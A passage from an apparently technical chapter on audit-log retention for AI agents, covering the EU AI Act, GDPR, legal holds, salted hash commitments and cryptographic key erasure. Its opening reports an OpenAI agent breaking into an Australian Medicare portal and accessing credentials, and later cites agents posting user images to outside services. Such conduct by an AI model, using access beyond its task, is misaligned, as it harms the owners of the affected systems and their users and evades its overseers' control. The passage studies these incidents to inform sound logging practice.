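In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June and the notification came on 10 September, 84 days later.

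Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the rest of the timeline, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It was already the early morning of 19 June in Canberra, so the gap was 83 days in Canberra time. OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for security tips. Staff first saw the email a day and a half after it arrived, and they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

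These accounts don't give the retention periods of OpenAI or the agency, but the dates show what different periods would have preserved.

| Retention period | Record of 19 June deleted on | State of knowledge by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 July | OpenAI had not found the breach |
| 60 days | 18 August | OpenAI had documented it; Australia didn't know |
| 90 days | 17 September | Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability two days earlier |
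| 180 days | 16 December | The government had finished a rapid review and tabled its correspondence |
| 365 days | 19 June 2027 | Australia plans to introduce AI legislation during 2027 |

OpenAI must still have had some record of the run eight weeks later, or its review could not have found the breach. If the records had been deleted after 30 days and no other copy existed, Australia might never have heard about the breach.

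A 90-day limit looks long enough to have the record when the email arrives, but OpenAI's account changed afterwards. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the company said on 29 September that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. By then the breach was 102 days old. Unless it had set a copy aside, an agency with 90-day logs would have lost its own record 12 days earlier and could not have used it to check either statement.

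Anyone can suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. OpenAI could have done so in August even with a 60-day limit, but Services Australia couldn't because it didn't know there was anything to save. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the agency's own systems had missed the breach and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The party that learns of an incident last therefore needs the longest retention, and this is often the owner of the affected website or mail server.

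More such discoveries are likely. OpenAI expects its review to take several months and has already contacted dozens of organisations, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026). WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce, an outside AI research lab, came across traces of OpenAI's agents on the open web and alerted the company. A firm alerted by an outsider needs its own log to confirm or dispute the claim.

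Reporting laws could shorten part of the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, and the government now plans to make notification compulsory (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, November). A strict deadline would have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's finding and its email, but would not have affected the eight weeks before the finding.

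One case can't establish how late incidents usually surface. Any count of past delays will also be too low, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

Keeping one log for a long time is of limited use if the records needed alongside it expire sooner. If the mail gateway keeps delivery records for a year but the authorisation server keeps approval records for only 90 days, an auditor who looks at e6 after four months will find no approval and can't tell whether one ever existed. The scheduled deletion leaves the auditor unable to decide, as the storage failure did in Zhao's worked case. The firm should give all the records needed to settle a claim the same retention period.

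### Six months under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. Three articles deal with the logs:

- Article 12, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
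- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep those logs for at least six months if it controls them. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which predates the 2026 amendments, makes an exception where other law, particularly data-protection law, says otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as the appliedAI Institute summarises it.

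Both retention rules also require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for a system whose mistakes take a year to appear.

None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The document agent in the example probably falls outside both lists because it drafts operations reports, but it would probably fall under Annex III if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

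A 180-day retention setting falls slightly short of the six-month minimum, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. A firm using that setting would delete every entry one to four days too early.

The Act leaves the technical details of logging to standards. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were drafts in 2025. A firm that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has cited the final version in the EU's Official Journal. In a chapter based on drafts from September 2026, Zhao still describes standards bodies as drafting guidance on logging, and found no available document that specifies which records would settle a particular claim. A firm that designs its log now should therefore make the fields and retention periods easy to change.

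### What old payloads expose

The small record of e2 shows only that the agent read a file on Monday, while the payload contains the forecast. Payloads from other sessions contain personal data about customers and colleagues, most of whom don't know the log has a copy.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may process only the personal data that its purpose requires, a rule known as data minimisation, and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no number of days for logs, so the firm has to justify its own retention period. Investigating leaks by email is a good reason to keep each email's recipients and sending time for a year, but a weaker reason to keep the full text of every prompt for that long, since most prompts never lead to an email.

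In January 2025, the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz made contact. The oldest entries were from 6 January, about three weeks before the report, so a 30-day retention limit would have deleted none of the logs. Short retention limits how much history a breach can expose, but the most recent weeks of records still need access control and a recorder that removes passwords before saving each record.

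Reusing stored data can also expose it. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that agents in its research environment had posted 53 user-uploaded images to outside services. According to Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*, the users had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, and the images had passed through a filter meant to remove identifying details. The images were retained user data rather than audit records, but a firm that uses old payloads to test agents or train a monitor takes a similar risk, and the GDPR may treat the new use as a separate purpose that needs its own justification.

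Data also stays sensitive for different lengths of time. A password in the log is useless to a thief once the firm has changed it, and the 41.7 million figure stops being secret when the firm publishes its results. A customer's medical condition may stay sensitive for life. This is a reason to set retention periods by type of content, since a single limit will be too long for some payloads and too short for others.

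### When a court wants the log

A court can also override a firm's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, so the order kept conversations that users had been told would disappear. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

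According to OpenAI, the order did not cover business customers on its Enterprise plan or customers whose contracts provided for no data retention and so left nothing to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The logs it had already saved stayed available to the case, and it had to keep preserving data from accounts the newspaper had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so some were almost three years old when Judge Wang ordered their disclosure.

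A court can't obtain records that a firm deleted before any dispute arose, which is a fair argument for short retention. That argument doesn't apply to deletion after a dispute becomes likely. In US federal courts, a party that should have preserved electronic records but failed to take reasonable steps to do so may have to make up for the loss, and a party that destroyed them to deprive the other side of them can lose the case. If the firm in the example shortened its retention from a year to 30 days the morning after the leak, a judge would probably see an attempt to get rid of e2. The same setting would be much easier to defend if the firm had chosen it two years earlier for privacy reasons.

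### Comparing 30, 180 and 365 days

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a firm's agents write 2,000 log entries a day, 60 of which have payloads containing personal or confidential data. The firm eventually investigates 20 incidents from one year. The delay for each incident is the time from the oldest entry the investigator needs (e2 in the example, not e6) to the day the incident is discovered. It is at most 30 days for eight incidents, 31 to 180 days for nine, 181 to 365 days for two and more than a year for one.

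If the firm records 60 sensitive payloads a day and keeps each for R days, the store contains 60 × R of them at any time. A thief who goes unnoticed for T days also gets the payloads added during that time, for a total of 60 × (R + T).

| Retention | Incidents with all entries intact | Sensitive payloads stolen in one copy | Stolen by a thief who stays 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 of 20 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
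| 180 days | 17 of 20 | 10,800 | 14,400 |
| 365 days | 19 of 20 | 21,900 | 25,500 |

Extending retention from 30 to 180 days preserves the evidence for nine more incidents and adds 9,000 sensitive payloads, or 1,000 per additional incident. Extending it from 180 to 365 days preserves the evidence for two more and adds 11,100 payloads, or 5,550 per additional incident. On these numbers, the first extension looks much easier to justify than the second.

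The last column weakens the case for very short retention. A thief who copies the store once gets 12 times as many payloads with 365-day retention as with 30-day retention, but a thief who stays for 60 days gets less than five times as many. Shutting that thief out on the first day would prevent the theft of 3,600 payloads whatever the retention period, which is two-thirds of the loss with 30-day retention but about a seventh with 365-day retention.

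The result depends heavily on the assumed delays. If three of the nine incidents in the middle group had taken 200 days to surface, the 180-day log would have covered only 14 incidents, and extending it to a year would have covered five more, at 2,220 extra payloads per incident. A firm can use the delays from its own past incidents, though its records exclude incidents it never found. The table also counts every payload equally, although one medical file may matter more than a thousand order numbers.

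### Keeping small records longer than payloads

The firm can keep different types of record for different periods. If it kept payloads for 30 days and small records for a year, it would have full evidence for eight of the 20 incidents and at least the outline of events for another 11. A single theft would still expose only 1,800 sensitive payloads.

For the leaked forecast, the outline would show that the agent read a confidential file, saved a note, drafted a report from the note and emailed it outside the firm after a click under r.mora's account. It wouldn't show whether the report contained the 41.7 million figure. The firm would need the payloads of e2 and e6 to find out, so it makes sense to keep payloads longer when they contributed to an external action.

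If five of each day's 60 sensitive payloads fall into that group, and the firm keeps those five for a year and the other 55 for 30 days, the store holds 5 × 365 + 55 × 30 = 3,475 sensitive payloads. That is less than a sixth of what it would hold if the firm kept all 60 for a year. The following policy applies this idea, with example periods that the firm would need to adjust to the law and its own delays.

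| Records | In the example | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | The agent's mail password | Never stored |
| Ordinary payloads | The request in e1 | 30 days |
| Payloads behind an external action | The forecast, note, draft and email in e2 to e6 | One year from the external action |
| Small records, including approvals | All six, without payloads | One year from the last entry derived from them |
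| Monitor's labels | "Confidential" on the note | As long as the note exists |
| Checkpoints | The hash and entry count sent to the auditor | As long as any record they cover |
| Anything under a legal hold | Whatever the case needs | Until release |

On Monday, nobody knows that e2 will lead to an external email, so the firm has to extend e2's retention period on Thursday, when e6 appears and the lineage graph connects the two. But if the agent waited 40 days before using the note, the firm would already have deleted the forecast's payload. The system could prevent this by keeping a payload as long as the agent's memory contains a note derived from it. If an agent rewrote its notes every week, however, the system would keep the original payload indefinitely, so personal data also needs a fixed maximum retention period.

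Small records are less sensitive than payloads, but they still contain personal data. A year of them shows when r.mora works, whom the account writes to and which actions it approved. Keeping them may also help r.mora, who can hardly contest an approval eight months later if the firm has deleted the record. The firm could delete records of harmless internal reads sooner and keep records of approvals for the whole year.

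A legal hold suspends deletion for the records that a dispute or investigation needs. For the leak, it could work as follows:

1. An authorised person writes an entry naming the case, the starting record (e6) and a date for review.
2. The system follows the lineage graph back from e6 and adds e5, e4, e3, e2 and e1 to the hold.
3. The deletion program checks the list of holds before every run and spares both the payloads and their keys.
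4. The firm asks the mail gateway's team, the authorisation server's team and the model provider to hold their matching records.
5. When the case ends, an authorised person releases the hold, and the next run deletes everything that is past its normal date.

If the lineage graph is missing edges, the hold could miss some records, so a person should also search for records that mention the forecast. The hold has to be narrow, because an order to keep all new logs, like the one against OpenAI, turns a tiered policy back into indefinite retention. The hold also needs the review date, because a forgotten hold keeps the forecast for years after anyone needs it.

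### Deleting e2's payload without breaking the chain

If each hash in the chain covers an entry's full text, removing the forecast changes the hash of e2 and sets off the same alarm as tampering. The firm can avoid this by hashing the payload separately and including only the result in the chain. Let c2 be a short value that commits the firm to the payload of e2. The hash of e2 is then:

h2 = H(small record of e2, c2, h1)

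After the firm deletes the payload, a verifier can still compute h2 from the small record, c2 and h1, and e3 still contains the correct value. She can confirm that e2 existed, where it stood in the log and that it had a payload, but not what the payload contained, unless somebody produces another copy. The log still needs a signed deletion order to distinguish a scheduled deletion from one by an insider.

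Small records eventually expire too. When the firm deletes the oldest ones, it keeps the hash of the last deleted entry as the starting point for the rest of the chain. An outside checkpoint from before the deletion can confirm that this hash is genuine.

### Why a bare hash can still reveal the figure

The simplest choice for c2 is the hash of the payload, but a hash hides its input only if nobody can guess that input. Suppose the planning folder returned a single line, "Revenue forecast: 41.7 million dollars". Someone who knows the format could hash the line with every figure from 0.1 to 999.9 million and compare each result with c2. That takes fewer than 10,000 attempts, which an ordinary laptop can finish in a fraction of a second. They could then recover the figure even after the firm had deleted the payload.

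Numbers that identify people are just as easy to guess. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and a computer that tries ten million a second can test them all in 100 seconds. A long document is much harder to guess, but a competitor with a stolen copy could hash it and learn that the agent had read exactly that version.

A salted commitment prevents this by adding a random value:

c2 = H(r2, payload of e2)

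r2 is 32 random bytes that the recorder creates for this payload alone. An attacker testing a guess about the revenue figure would also have to guess r2, which has 2^256 possible values. To prove what e2 contained, the firm discloses the payload and r2, and the verifier recomputes c2. When the firm deletes the payload, it also deletes r2.

The salt must stay secret here, unlike a password salt, which websites often store next to the hash because it only has to make an attacker work on each password separately. If the firm put r2 in the small record, anyone with the record could try all 10,000 figures again. The firm also can't use the same random value for every entry, because an auditor who received it to check e6 could use it to test guesses about e2.

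Salting makes it harder to compare the log with a second record. The mail gateway computes its own fingerprint of the attached report, and a salted value in e6 wouldn't match it. The two systems could instead compute both fingerprints with a shared secret key. Neither fingerprint would then reveal much to someone without the key, and the firm could destroy the key when the period for comparing the records ends. Anyone who steals the key can test guesses against every fingerprint made with it, so the firm should change the key regularly.

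### Destroying the key, and every key above it

Deleting a payload from one disk leaves the copies on other disks. Cryptographic erasure means encrypting the payload before storing it and later destroying every key anyone could use to decrypt it. Encrypted copies may remain on backups and write-once storage, but nobody can read them.

Deleting every copy of a key is not enough in the key hierarchy, because anyone who holds a parent key can derive it again. If the firm deletes only k2, the key to the forecast in e2, anyone with Monday's epoch key, K1, can recreate k2. If the firm also deletes K1, anyone with the master secret can still recreate both keys.

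| Keys destroyed | Keys kept | Can someone still decrypt e2? |
|---|---|---|
| k2 | K1 and the master secret | Yes, by deriving k2 from K1 |
| k2 and K1 | The master secret | Yes, by deriving K1 and then k2 |
| k2, K1 and the master secret | k1, k3 and K2, saved beforehand | No, and the other five payloads stay readable |
| All keys | None | No, but the other five payloads are also lost |

The third row works because k1 and k3 open Monday's other payloads and K2 opens all of Thursday's. The firm would then need a new master secret for next week. With a hundred events per epoch, erasing one payload this way would mean saving 99 separate keys, which would be tedious to repeat for every deletion. A binary tree of keys reduces the number. Each key produces the two below it, down to one key per payload. In a tree with 1,024 payload keys, the firm can erase one payload by saving the ten keys that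 branch off its path, then destroying the payload's own key and the ten above it. The firm can still get the other 1,023 payload keys from the ten it saved.

It is simpler to give every payload its own random key and keep the keys in a small, separate store. Deleting a key then makes only that payload permanently unreadable, because the key can't be derived again. At 2,000 entries a day and 32 bytes per key, a year of keys takes only about 23 megabytes. For ordinary expiry, the firm could instead encrypt each day's payloads in one tier under a random daily key and destroy that key after 30 days. However, it couldn't then erase or hold a single payload without re-encrypting it separately.

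Splitting the master secret into shares protects it against loss but makes it harder to erase. If any three of five shares can rebuild it, at least three holders have to destroy theirs before the secret is gone. An auditor who received key k2 last month may still have it, and nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A hardware key store can prevent keys from leaving it, which is better evidence that there are no other copies than an administrator's word, but only if the key was created inside it.

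### Backups, second writers and everything derived from e2

Backups keep records longer than the firm may intend. If the firm deletes unencrypted payloads after 30 days and keeps each backup for 35, the last copy disappears on about day 65. Encrypting the payloads and deleting the keys avoids this only if the backups don't also contain the keys. The firm should back up the key store separately and keep those backups for a few days at most, even though losing the store and all its recent backups would make the payloads unreadable.

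Restoring a backup can also bring e2 back, so after every restore the firm has to repeat the deletions made since that backup. This requires a list of deleted entries, which should contain only their identifiers and be stored somewhere other than the disk being restored.

A second writer's copies are harder to delete because its value comes from being outside the firm's control. The mail gateway may have kept only a recipient and a fingerprint, but a log of model traffic contains the whole forecast. The company that serves the model may also have a copy, with its own retention period. Destroying k2 doesn't affect copies that are unencrypted or encrypted under other keys. The firm can require deletion in its contracts and send each writer the identifiers of expired records. It shouldn't be able to delete the second copies itself, because it could then remove the evidence of an email that the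 harness never logged.

No one can delete an anchor on a public blockchain. This matters less with salted commitments, because an anchor of the whole log reveals nothing about the forecast to a reader who has no other records. If a bare hash of e2 were published there, anyone could test guesses about the revenue figure against it forever.

The forecast also lives on in the entries derived from it. The lineage graph gives the firm a list to work through:

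| Where the forecast went | What the firm can do |
|---|---|
| Note saved in e3 | Delete it from the agent's memory as well as from the log |
| Note loaded in e4 | Delete the payload, which repeats the note |
| Draft in e5 | Delete it, or remove the figures |
| Report emailed in e6 | Delete its own copies and ask the recipient to do the same |
| Monitor's saved state | Delete the source text and summaries; keep the label if the note survives |
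| Search index built from the log | Remove the entries and rebuild the affected part |

The firm has to make this list before it deletes e2, because some of the edges come from comparing texts and nobody can repeat the comparison once e2 is gone. It should also search for the figure itself, since the graph may have missed a copy. The graph may also include documents that took nothing from the forecast, and deleting them would destroy useful work and evidence. A person should check any document connected to e2 only by a weak edge.

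If the firm trained its monitor on a year of logs, including their payloads, the monitor may have memorised parts of the forecast, and deleting the log doesn't remove them from the model. The reliable remedy is to retrain without those logs, which is expensive for a large model. Keeping sensitive payloads out of training takes far less effort.

After the forecast is deleted, a monitor can't compare new emails with the forecast's text and has to rely on the label. This is a good reason to keep the label as long as the agent still has the note.

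### What the law leaves open

It is unclear whether the six-month minimum covers payloads. Article 12 requires a log of events, but it lists specific contents, such as the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. A firm might reasonably treat the small record of e2 as the event and delete the forecast after 30 days. A regulator investigating harm might object that nobody can work out what the system did from a log without the content. For high-risk systems, the cautious choice is to keep payloads for six months when they affected a decision about a person.

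The Act and the GDPR also each make an exception for the other when a person asks a firm to erase an entry before the six months are up. Article 19 of the Act applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation. The GDPR exception probably protects entries that the Act requires, but only if the firm kept no more than it had to. Courts cannot test this until the duty to keep the entries applies.

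Lawyers also disagree about whether what remains after deletion is still personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains that encrypted or hashed personal data is generally still personal data. In September of that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the identifying details replaced is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. By that reasoning, a salted commitment should stop being personal data once nobody has the payload or the random value, but no court has decided this for an audit log. Cryptographic erasure is similarly uncertain. NIST accepts it as a way to clear storage media, but a European regulator need not accept it as erasure, particularly if the encryption might one day be broken.

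The retention duty covers only logs under the control of the provider or deployer, so it may not require anyone to keep a model provider's copy of a prompt, even though that copy may be the best evidence of what an agent read. The text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after their release, which may help with some of this. If the guidance arrives on that date, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to adjust their logs before the duty begins.
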